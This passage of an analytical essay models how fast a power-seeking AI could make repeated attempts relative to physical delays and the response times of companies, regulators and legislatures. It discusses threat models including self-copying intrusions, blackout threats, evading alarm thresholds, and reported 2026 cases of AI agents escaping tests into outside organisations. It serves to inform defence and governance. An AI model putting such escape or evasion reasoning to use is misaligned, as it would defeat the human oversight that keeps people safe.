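Much of what a model writes is reasoning that comes before the answer. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra took 200 seconds to begin its answer at its highest effort setting and 6 seconds at the medium setting. At 45 tokens a second, 200 seconds of reasoning is about 9,000 tokens, or nearly 7,000 words.

Suppose the false email in the earlier example is 150 words long and takes a person ten minutes to draft. At medium effort, the AI would need about 10 seconds, 6 to think and 4 to write, so it would be 60 times faster than the person. At the highest effort, it would need nearly three and a half minutes and be only three times faster. The medium-effort ratio of 60 is well above the 13 in the table because people compose far more slowly than they talk. Comparing the AI with human speech can therefore understate its advantage as well as overstate it.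 The effort setting also affects the advantage more than the token rate does.

More reasoning improves an AI's results, but by less and less. On Artificial Analysis' own set of test tasks, Astra scored 43 at the lowest reasoning setting, taking 3.1 minutes a task, and 55 at the "high" setting, taking 8 minutes. The highest setting scored 57 but took 19.2 minutes, so an AI that needed to act quickly would probably not use it.

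AI systems have a much smaller speed advantage on longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a set of 108 realistic computer tasks. In one of them, the agent files an expense claim, which involves following a tutorial, using an old reimbursement website, finding the right amount among messy receipts, checking it against email and bank records, and reacting to a new message that changes the task halfway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work. OpenAI reports that, on the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. Astra is therefore about 2.4 times as fast as a skilled person, and Sol about 1.3 times as fast.

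These ratios are rough because OpenAI's times come from simulated delays, its scores cover only a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and the human figure is a median over the full set of tasks. Even so, only a very large error could turn a ratio of 2.4 into 100.

The number of steps explains part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. A tool call is one use of the computer, such as a click or a command. After each call, the model has to wait for the computer, read the new state of the screen and decide what to do next. One second of delay per call adds more than five minutes to the average task. The model may also write a paragraph of reasoning before each click, even on a familiar form that a person would fill in without much thought.

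Mistakes take up more of the time. Astra's score of 72.6% includes credit for unfinished work, and such scores can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. In the benchmark's own tests in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% in partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Agents dropped stated requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. If every failed run meant starting again, an AI that took 40 minutes a run would need to complete at least 42% of its runs to match a person's 1.6 hours per finished task.

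Amdahl's law applies here too. If generating text takes half of the 40 minutes, running the model 14 times faster would cut the task to about 21 minutes, making the AI 4.5 times as fast as a person instead of 2.4 times. OpenAI's own use of Ultrafast fits this pattern. Its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and OpenAI expects the faster model to allow several rounds in a working day. That is a large gain but probably well short of fourteenfold, because the experiments take time to run.

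### How fast people react and choose

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a quarter of a second after it does. Once it has started, GPT-6 Astra writes about nine words in that time at its standard speed, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware writes 140. But the median delay before the first token was 1.1 seconds for Astra's Fast mode on Vercel's servers, so a frontier language model would be slower than almost any healthy adult in a simple reaction test. An ordinary program can react in well under a millisecond, and an AI that needs to react quickly can write one, as people do.

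Harder judgements take people longer. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on how machines might imitate human limits, allows up to a tenth of a second for the brain to process a complex image. Choosing a response and acting on it take additional time. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which the psychologist W. E. Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number. Each doubling of the options therefore adds about the same delay. Zheng and Meister put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so each doubling adds roughly a fifth of a second. People also handle decisions one at a time, so they have to finish responding to one signal before responding to the next.

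Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour as a whole has a rate of about 10 bits a second. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The rate is about 18 bits a second for memorising a shuffled deck of cards at record speed, 10 for playing the computer game StarCraft professionally, and 28 to 45 for reading.

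*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that the estimate counts only what changes the outcome of the task. A typist adds information by pressing a different key, but not by pressing the same key harder. The estimate therefore describes how quickly a person can influence events, which is close to what matters in a contest. It does not measure how much computing is done by the brain, whose senses take in something like a billion bits a second.

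By the same measure, GPT-6 Astra produces about 175 bits a second at its standard speed and GPT-5.6 Sol about 2,800 on Ultrafast, if their text is as unpredictable as ordinary English. These rates are about 18 and 280 times the human figure. A language model's output may be more predictable than a person's, which would lower both ratios. This comparison doesn't independently confirm the table above, because both count words.

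### Testing the quoted multiples

Critch, like Yudkowsky and Soares, gets a speed ratio of ten million by dividing a processor's billion clock cycles per second by a neuron's hundred spikes per second. This ratio doesn't compare speeds of thought, because neither a cycle nor a spike is a thought, and a machine needs far more cycles than a brain needs spikes to do the same task.

A person who speaks 160 words a minute takes 0.375 seconds per word, long enough for a neuron to fire about 37 times. GPT-6 Astra takes 28 milliseconds per word, long enough for a clock running at a billion ticks per second to tick 28 million times. The clock is ten million times faster than the neuron, but the machine uses about 750,000 times as many ticks per word. Dividing ten million by 750,000 gives 13, which is how many times faster than speech the table shows the model to be. Fetching parameters, exchanging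 partial results and working through the layers in order use up nearly all of the clock's apparent advantage.

The ratio also depends on which neuron one picks. According to Zheng and Meister, the average neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second, and dividing by that rate would raise the ratio to a few hundred million. They add that a single such neuron transmits about 10 bits a second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour, so the speed of one component is a poor guide to the speed of the whole system.

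Yudkowsky and Soares's lower figure of ten thousand is better founded, because it at least allows for the work the hardware has to do to match each spike. But if a simulated brain needed a hundred updates for every second of its own experience, running it at ten thousand times human speed would require one update every microsecond. A single exchange of results between H100s takes several times that long, so a brain spread across any number of H100s could not run at that speed, though one on a machine built for the purpose might.

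Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed fits the measurements well for writing and short pieces of thinking. Ordinary services produce text at 13 to 24 times the speed of speech, and the email at medium effort came out at 60 times. His "hundreds of times" matches raw text output from near-frontier models on the fastest hardware, but few other measurements.

His figure of ten AI actions to each of ours is well above the 2.4 from OSWorld 2.0, but the two roughly agree if we count actions over a week. A person works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while an AI can work all of them, or about four times as many. Multiplying that by 2.4 gives about ten. The agreement is partly luck, and it doesn't hold when the AI is compared with an institution that works in shifts, as a national security adviser's staff would in a crisis.

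### A range for each kind of work

The evidence supports different values of *s* for different kinds of work, all for models at or near the frontier in late 2026.

| Kind of work | Speed relative to a person |
|---|---|
| Reacting to a simple signal | Slower, at about a quarter of human speed or less |
| Drafting or planning something short | 3 to 60 times, depending on effort |
| Producing text, ordinary service | 10 to 30 times |
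| Producing text, specialised hardware | About 200 times |
| Long tasks on a computer | 1 to 3 times, perhaps 5 with faster hardware |

The last row compares the time taken for whole tasks, including waits, so it probably understates how fast the AI thinks. It may still be the most relevant row for most attempts at gaining power, since these consist largely of long, connected tasks. For planning and writing, 100 times human speed is a reasonable upper assumption, and at that speed most of the time per attempt in the email example is already spent waiting. No measurement so far supports a figure in the thousands for a frontier model.

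Hardware that makes one copy of a model faster could run more copies instead, and near the maximum speed, going faster means running far fewer copies. By Erdil's figures, 48 H100s can run one copy of Llama 3.1 405B at 122 tokens a second, or 348 copies at half that speed if the chips are split into six groups of eight. The doubled price of Astra's Fast mode suggests that the reduction in copies is much smaller further from the maximum speed.

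The 348 copies could search 348 sets of files at once, but the single copy finishes its thinking in half the time on a job whose steps must be done in order.

An AI may not be able to use the fastest hardware. OpenAI offers Ultrafast only to selected customers while capacity is short, so a copy that escaped to ordinary rented chips would run closer to ordinary speed. The speed of those chips improves slowly. Erdil finds that each new generation from Nvidia raises the speed available at a given cost per token by about 25%. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about ten generations. The recent jumps in speed came from new chip designs, and more jumps could come sooner than that trend implies.

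## Delays set by the physical world and by other people

An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a human spends little of most attempts thinking, so the number of attempts it can make depends mainly on the waiting time *d*. This wait can be a fraction of a second for sending a message between two computers, or several years for building a power station.

### From a signal to a power station

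Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second. The far side of the world is about 20,000 km away, so a signal needs about a fifth of a second to get there and back. An AI can avoid most of that delay by running on a computer near its target. Logging in to a system takes about a second. Building a program (turning source code into software that runs) takes seconds to hours.

People are slower and less regular. Someone may answer a message within ten minutes during office hours, but not answer one sent on Friday evening until Monday. Some bank transfers arrive at once, but others take days, and so do most deliveries. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments take months and experiments on people often take years. Factories and large power stations usually take years to build.

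The table below uses one round value for each delay. The biological values fall within Amodei's ranges, but the others are illustrations, and real delays may be very different. Each count is the ceiling *W*/*d*, rounded down, assuming that thinking takes no time and that each attempt has to wait for the result of the one before.

| Delay | Assumed length | Attempts in a day | Attempts in 30 days | Attempts in a year |
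|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to the far side of the world and back | 0.2 seconds | 432,000 | 13 million | 158 million |
| Login | 1 second | 86,400 | 2.6 million | 32 million |
| Software build | 5 minutes | 288 | 8,640 | 105,120 |
| Prompt reply from a person | 10 minutes | 144 | 4,320 | 52,560 |
| Bank transfer or delivery | 2 days | 0 | 15 | 182 |
| Cell culture | 1 week | 0 | 4 | 52 |
| Animal experiment | 3 months | 0 | 0 | 4 |
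| Human trial | 1 year | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Factory | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large power station | 5 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top rows of the table overestimate how many attempts an AI could make when other systems or people cause delays. If a website locks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, an attacker gets fewer than 500 guesses a day, compared with 86,400 at one guess per second. If a person answers within ten minutes, but only during an eight-hour working day, the AI can have 48 exchanges with them a day, or about 1,000 a month.

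Most attempts involve several of these delays, and the longest usually takes up most of the total time. Suppose an AI has to pay for a server by bank transfer, build a program on it and then log in somewhere. The transfer takes two days and everything else takes about five minutes. If the AI has to pay again for each attempt, it gets 14 attempts a month.

### Arguments that the delays bind

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do, but its account of what would hold AI back applies here too. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and Amodei asks what would similarly limit a project that had all the intelligence it could use. He lists five factors:

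- The outside world moves at its own speed, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments.
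- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Slow experiments and physical laws lengthen *d*. Missing data and chaos make it hard to predict whether a plan will work, so the AI has to find out by trying, and *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is lower. Human constraints are less dependable, because Amodei describes them for an AI that respects them and notes that an AI without good values might not. A lawbreaking AI could ignore ethics committees and building permits, but it would still have to wait for cells to divide and concrete to set. Some of the delay that Amodei expects in medicine would therefore not apply to an AI trying to seize power.

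Dario Amodei assumes that AI will work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, only a tenfold gain. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws will hold AI back more than Amodei expects.

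In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies develop it into products, people start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the early stages depend on lessons from the later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about 20 years to develop, because engineers have had to test each stage of development in painstaking field trials.

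Narayanan and Kapoor add that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and tests of economic policy. They think this sets "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition", because such experiments can harm society and societies will probably not let AI developers expand them quickly. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

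The argument is about the economy, and only part of it applies to a bid for power. New technology spreads slowly, mostly because buyers have to choose it, learn to use it and come to trust it. An intruder can skip these steps by taking over systems that other people have already installed. Slow adoption would protect people only by leaving fewer such systems to take over.

The point about experiments applies better. An AI that wants to know how a particular ministry reacts to a forged order may have to send one, because it has no identical ministry to practise on. But the AI won't care about the social costs, so it is limited by the time the ministry takes to react and the risk of exposure.

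A reply titled *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start does not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, but physical delays, such as the time concrete takes to set, do not depend on whether AI resembles earlier technologies.

One reader who responded to Critch's slow-motion video objected on physical grounds. The energy needed to move an object rises with the square of its speed, so moving it 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy. The reader gave the example of a military drone that waits for a human operator to approve each shot. An AI that seized the drone could remove that wait, but the drone would still fly only as fast as its motors and battery allowed.

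Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a three-tonne delivery van travelling at 50 km/h has about 0.08 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy. At 5,000 km/h, about four times the speed of sound, it would need 800 kilowatt-hours, and it would fall apart long before reaching that speed.

The objection is right about the physics, but physical limits don't cause the delay in most rows of the table. A bank transfer doesn't require moving any goods, and a parcel spends much of its two days sitting in depots. An AI could shorten that wait by choosing a nearer supplier or paying for priority, without making anything move faster. The objection holds best for heavy transport, construction and armies.

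### Ways around a slow step

An AI could start many slow steps at once. Suppose that one of a thousand chemical recipes works and each test takes a week. Testing them one after another would take almost ten years on average, while a laboratory with a thousand dishes would have the answer in a week. But if the work has ten week-long stages and each depends on the result of the last, it takes ten weeks however many dishes there are. Amodei thinks most important discoveries in biology are independent enough for researchers to pursue many at once. He expects a massive amount of parallel work, but with some delay that nobody can remove.

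Parallel attempts have another drawback for an AI that has to stay hidden. If each purchase of suspicious equipment has a 1% chance of alerting somebody, 100 purchases have a 63% chance of alerting at least one person. All of them would be under way before the first alarm, which helps the AI if one success is enough. If they all fail, it has exposed 100 routes and has only one round of results to learn from.

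The most natural way to use fast thinking seems to be planning better before each slow step. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tested the limits of such planning in a simulation. An agent searches among 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 could be useful and 900 never are. It knows a tenth of the useful ones at the start, and can test some of the useful ones only after confirming others. The agent's intelligence, *β*, is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. Each test takes the same time for every agent, 1 unit in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one.

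If a share *r* of the available hypotheses would pay off, the chance that the next test does so is

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

Luuk sets *β* at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, each test has a 19% chance of giving a useful result for the ordinary agent and a 91% chance for the superintelligent one, which therefore makes progress 4.8 times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1), however rare useful hypotheses are. If each test takes a week and one hypothesis in ten is useful, the ordinary agent needs about five weeks per useful result and the superintelligent one just over a week. Even a perfect planner would need a full week.

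In the simulation, a perfect planner took 902 time units to finish in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. This gap of about 95 times mostly results from Luuk's choice to make each physical test 100 times as long. The limit of nine likewise follows from the chosen values of *β* and is not evidence of how much better real AI systems will plan. The model also lets the agent run only one test at a time, and each test settles one hypothesis, whereas a clever scientist might design an experiment that settles ten.

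Still, in the model, planning raises *p* without changing *d*, which may help a great deal when attempts are few. In the earlier case of four attempts in a fortnight, raising *p* from 5% to 50% would raise the total chance of success from 19% to 94%. For slow routes, then, fast thinking could be dangerous mainly because it improves each attempt. How much it does so depends on whether the AI can learn what it needs from existing records. Luuk gives the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012, as an example of a case where it could not.

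An AI could also avoid slow steps by keeping to digital routes, which Luuk accepts as the main exception to the argument. Trial and error on a computer can be fast and parallel, and a machine-speed money transfer or a change to a cloud account takes effect before anybody can intervene. He proposes putting slow steps back in. When he added ten points at which the digital agent had to wait for authorisation, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The ordinary agent wastes most of its time on useless tests, so the extra waits make less difference to it.

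Requiring two people to approve a payment, or a physical key to change a critical system, would have this effect outside a simulation. But the owner of a digital system decides how much delay to build in, and Luuk notes that companies have commercial reasons to give AI agents wide access and to remove approvals that slow them down.

An AI could hire people to do physical work. Amodei assumes that powerful AI could direct laboratory staff and order materials online, and some readers who answered Critch imagined an AI that held a thousand conversations at once, earned money from a thousand jobs and set up companies with human employees. Hiring people could let an AI without a body cause harm, but it would do less to reduce delays, because employees still have to travel, sleep and wait for parts, and adding workers speeds up a job only if they can divide it among themselves.

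Employees are also potential witnesses. If each of 50 employees had a 1% chance of raising the alarm in a given month, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. It might be far lower if the work looked ordinary, because somebody who unpacks computers in a rented warehouse has little reason to ask who will use them.

Over a longer period, an AI could shorten these delays. Amodei expects AI to find new methods, such as using cells in a dish to answer questions that used to need live animals. He also thinks some delays are longer than necessary. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he believes two months would have been enough. Critics of his essay think he underestimates how much AI could shorten delays, and one argued that humanlike robots alone could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

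A shortcut takes time to develop, though. If the AI needs a time *T* to cut the wait from *d* to *d*′, it can make (*W* − *T*)/*d*′ attempts in the window instead of *W*/*d*. It gains only if

*T* < *W*(1 − *d*′/*d*).

Replacing a 13-week animal experiment with a one-week cell culture would give an AI more attempts within a year if the culture took less than 48 weeks to develop. If it took six months, the AI could make 26 attempts that year instead of four. If people responded within two weeks, the culture would not be ready in time. An AI that has already alarmed people therefore has to use existing methods, while one that can work unnoticed for years could develop methods that make its later attempts much faster.

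### Causing damage and gaining lasting control

Many physical systems already run electronically, and they can fail far faster than anyone could build them. On 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal failed completely. The table below gives the main events from a preliminary timeline by ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
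| 12:32:57 | Power stations in southern Spain begin to disconnect, removing an estimated 2,200 megawatts within 20 seconds |
| 12:33:18 to 12:33:21 | The grid's frequency falls to 48.0 hertz, from a normal 50, and automatic systems start cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | Protection devices disconnect the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses completely |
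| 12:44 | Operators restore the first line from France |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese power stations restart without outside power, after earlier attempts failed |
| 00:22 the next day | Operators finish restoring Portugal's transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | Operators finish restoring Spain's |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first disconnection. Digital Substation gives about 90 seconds for the cascade, which fits the investigators' later factual report because that report starts its account at 12:32:00. Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand, and Portugal lost all 5,900 megawatts of its own.

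The blackout happened without an attack on the grid. The final investigation, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, found a combination of technical causes, including power swings, poor voltage control and uneven ability to steady the system. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. Operators had dealt with two periods of swings in the half hour before, but 27 seconds was too short for a considered human decision, and the responses in that time were preset. The automatic cuts did not stop the Iberian grid from collapsing, although the rest of continental Europe had no significant disturbance.

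Portugal's operators needed almost 12 hours to restore power and Spain's needed about 15 and a half, some 2,000 times as long as the collapse, even though they had trained staff, intact power stations and help from neighbouring countries. Retrying a physical action can be slow even when everyone cooperates. Two Portuguese stations failed to restart at first, and the first of them to succeed did so more than three and a half hours after the collapse.

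An AI that caused such a blackout would have cut off power to two countries without gaining control of either. To control the grid, it would have to restart the power stations, keep supply and demand balanced, obtain fuel and spare parts, and stop engineers from taking the equipment back by hand. Unless it had a large force of robots, it would need thousands of people to keep cooperating. Similarly, a burst of automated trading can destroy a great deal of value in minutes without giving anyone lasting control of an economy.

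The ability to cause damage can still help an AI gain control. It could threaten to cause a blackout unless it received money, computers or legal rights. The threat might work without any power being cut, but officials would have to believe it, debate it and comply, at human speed. Meanwhile, engineers could look for the weakness the threat had revealed. A blackout could also keep defenders busy while the AI tried something else, which would lengthen the response window for the second attempt.

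An AI that had killed or disabled most of the people who could oppose it would no longer need their consent. But today's data centres depend on people for electricity, cooling and replacement chips, so an AI that did this before it had machines able to do that work would soon lose its own hardware. Getting those machines would involve the delays in the bottom rows of the table.

### Which bids for power allow many retries

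An AI could make the most attempts when trying to break into computers. If each attempt means waiting five minutes and defenders need a day to close the route, the AI has time for 288 attempts, though many may be repeats with no chance of success. Once it has access to another machine, it can copy itself there about as quickly. Whatever it gains this way is easy to copy and hard to remove with certainty, so it can outlast the intrusion. It still depends on buildings that other people can enter and shut down.

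Fraud and attempts to win over officials or employees fall in the middle. An AI can approach thousands of people in parallel, but it may have to wait days for each to decide, and a bank or ministry can add a further check. In a month, it might learn from 15 rounds of attempts if the slowest step takes two days, or from four if it must wait for a committee that meets weekly.

Attempts that require new factories, weapons, laboratories or power stations allow very few retries, often just one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that physical limits rule out a fast takeover and so give society time to observe, debate and respond. That conclusion holds only if people can recognise the preparations. Inspectors could visit a factory during the three years it takes to build and still miss its purpose, because it may look like any other factory.

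Many plans combine slow and fast steps, so the number of attempts depends on which steps the AI has to repeat after a failure. Suppose it spends six months setting up a company that can buy laboratory equipment, and each attempt after that takes a week. The AI can make 26 attempts in the first year if the company survives each failure, but only one if a failure exposes the company and the AI has to set up another. Investigators who find a failed experiment therefore delay the AI much more by tracing who paid for it than by confiscating the equipment.

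## How long institutions take to notice, decide and respond

A company, a regulator and a parliament may all respond to the same attempt by an AI to gain power, but on very different timescales. The length of the response window *W* therefore depends on the institution, as does the length of the "one decision" during which a fast AI might make many attempts.

### Decision cycles within decision cycles

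Suppose again that an AI is emailing a company's employees to get a password. The mail filter may block the emails. If it doesn't, the person on call at the help desk can lock a stolen account. Managers can take the accounts system offline or stop using the AI altogether. A regulator can make every company that runs such an AI change its methods, and a legislature can give the regulator powers it lacks. Each has its own decision cycle, and the fast ones complete many cycles in the time the slow ones take to complete one.

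The table below gives a usual range for each level and a round, illustrative value for *W*. The counts use the attempt times from the email example (70 minutes at human speed and 10.6 minutes at a hundred times human speed).

| Who responds | Usual range | What they can close | Assumed *W* | Attempts at human speed | Attempts at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic controls | Milliseconds to seconds | A known sender or pattern | 1 second | 0 | 0 |
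| On-call staff | Minutes to hours | An account or a computer | 2 hours | 1 | 11 |
| Management | Hours to days | A whole service | 2 days | 41 | 271 |
| Regulators | Weeks to months | A practice at many companies | 90 days | 1,850 | 12,200 |
| Legislatures | Years | A gap in the law | 3 years | 22,500 | 149,000 |

In the three slowest rows, making the AI a hundred times faster multiplies the number of attempts by less than seven. Moving the decision from on-call staff to managers multiplies it by about 24, and moving it from managers to a regulator multiplies it by 45. For this kind of attempt, the number therefore depends more on who has to act than on how fast the AI thinks.

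If several levels can each close a route, the fastest one sets *W*. But if one level needs another's permission, their times add up. For example, a help desk might recognise the attack within an hour but wait another day for a manager's approval to take the accounts system offline, which gives the AI up to 25 hours.

An AI might therefore prefer routes that only a regulator or a legislature can close, such as legally buying influence through a chain of companies. These routes usually involve long waits too. If each attempt takes three months of contracts and registrations, a three-year window allows 12 attempts rather than 149,000.

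### The public response to the July 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The government responses show how long the slow levels take. The table counts the days from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed its breach.

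| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | 17 | The European Commission gains powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models |
| 26 August | 41 | News breaks that the Commission has sent questions to more than 30 AI companies |
| 29 September | 75 | AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |
| 14 October | 90 | Reports say the Commission has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions |
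| 3 December | 140 | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |
| 4 December | 141 | Reports say the Commission is preparing formal investigations |
| 31 December | 168 | Deadline for companies to form safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | 199 | Deadline for minimum internal standards |

The Commission can now demand documents and access to models for testing, order companies to correct problems, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It sent companies requests for information within 24 days of gaining these powers (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). But a request is only a preliminary step before a possible investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

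OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the decision to open formal investigations could slip to January.

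By day 141, the Commission had not publicly ordered either company to change anything. It had learned of the breaches almost immediately because the companies disclosed them, so nearly all of the delay came from interpreting the breaches and deciding how to respond. Staffing may be one reason, since Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* indicates that fewer than a third of the office's staff work on AI safety. Another is that the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers an escape during a test. If they are right, lawmakers would have to amend the Act before the Commission could apply it to such escapes. The Commission first proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce these rules.

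The American response was voluntary. The September accord, described in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), promised audits and protections against AI systems entering places they should not, but gave no dates. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the task force overseeing AI had adopted its charter. Seven weeks later, six companies agreed to the deadlines in the table. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

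An AI whose attempts took three days each could have made 47 of them in 141 days if no one but a regulator could stop it, but that calculation is unfair to the regulators. Outside investigators concentrated on what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July, so governments were responding to an episode that was largely over, and their task was to make the next one less likely. The timeline is good evidence of how long governments take when there is no ongoing emergency, but weaker evidence of how they would act during an attack that was still spreading.

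Legislatures are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, in which time AI can go from a toy to his "country of geniuses". He accepts that this slowness is often justified, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. He also admits that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks, which nobody could yet describe precisely. But he thinks the first policy steps of 2026 came at least a year too late. He proposes giving government a standing power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Congress would need years to create this power, but an agency could then use it without going back to Congress each time.

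### Decisions that take minutes

Governments move faster when the danger is obvious. In October 1962, US President John F. Kennedy and his advisers took 13 days to end the Cuban missile crisis. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the same events at ten times the speed, which would have left them 31 hours. Having less time can also make the response worse. The paper quotes the president's brother Robert, who took part and believed that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, the course they chose "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks."

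Governments have prepared to decide within minutes how to respond to a missile attack. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that time. Detecting and assessing the launch takes up part of this time, so a president who wanted to fire back before the missiles landed might have ten minutes or less to decide. This is possible only because people have done most of the work beforehand. Officers watch the sensors day and night and know whom to call, the president can decide without a vote, and planners have already written the options.

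Missile warning systems have repeatedly raised false alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared as a Soviet attack on screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused a similar alarm, and bomber crews started their engines. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with far more than five. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews.

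In all four cases, people had a few minutes to compare the alarm with other evidence. A system that launched automatically would not have given them that time. Nobody fired, but this is only partly reassuring, because four is a small number of cases and a single mistake could have killed millions.

Officials who receive a nuclear warning also have an unusually clear question to answer. They need to know whether missiles are on their way, and they can usually tell from radar. An attack by an AI may look like many other things. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which participants played senior US security officials facing a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. In the second half, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through networks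 worldwide.

The organisers ran the exercise four times with different people. The officials taking part did not know what to do until they knew who was attacking, because what they would have done about China was incompatible with what they would have done about a rogue AI. They also noted that much of the necessary information would belong to the owners of the affected networks, and that the United States had no plan for finding the compromised systems and shutting them down. The week's delay was part of the script, so it does not measure how long tracing a real attack would take.

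### Deciding in advance

A preset response removes decision time from *W* without requiring anyone to think faster. If a company needs one minute to notice an attack, two hours to decide what to do and five minutes to act, deciding in advance cuts *W* from 126 minutes to 6.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls such responses circuit-breakers and points to trading halts, power grids that disconnect when their frequency leaves its normal range, and nuclear reactors that shut themselves down. He proposes similar devices for AI at three levels. A single facility could have automatic kill switches and limits on how many decisions an AI may make in a given time. A government could prepare to cut networks into segments, and several governments could agree in advance on joint shutdowns. The system should disconnect if the circuit-breaker fails or somebody tampers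 with it.

But Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers mainly for accidents, such as when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. Against an AI that is deliberately working against people, he prefers escalating measures that officials authorise step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the danger is over, because an opponent adapts. For example, an AI that knows the trigger is 100 failed logins an hour can stop at 99. An AI making repeated bids for power is the kind of opponent he has in mind, so his argument weakens the case for relying on preset responses to solve the problem of speed.

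The limit still helps the defenders, because it holds however fast the AI thinks. The two approaches also work together if an automatic pause stops the attempt until officials have decided on the larger steps. If the pause ends after 15 minutes but officials need two days to decide, it delays the AI by only 15 minutes.

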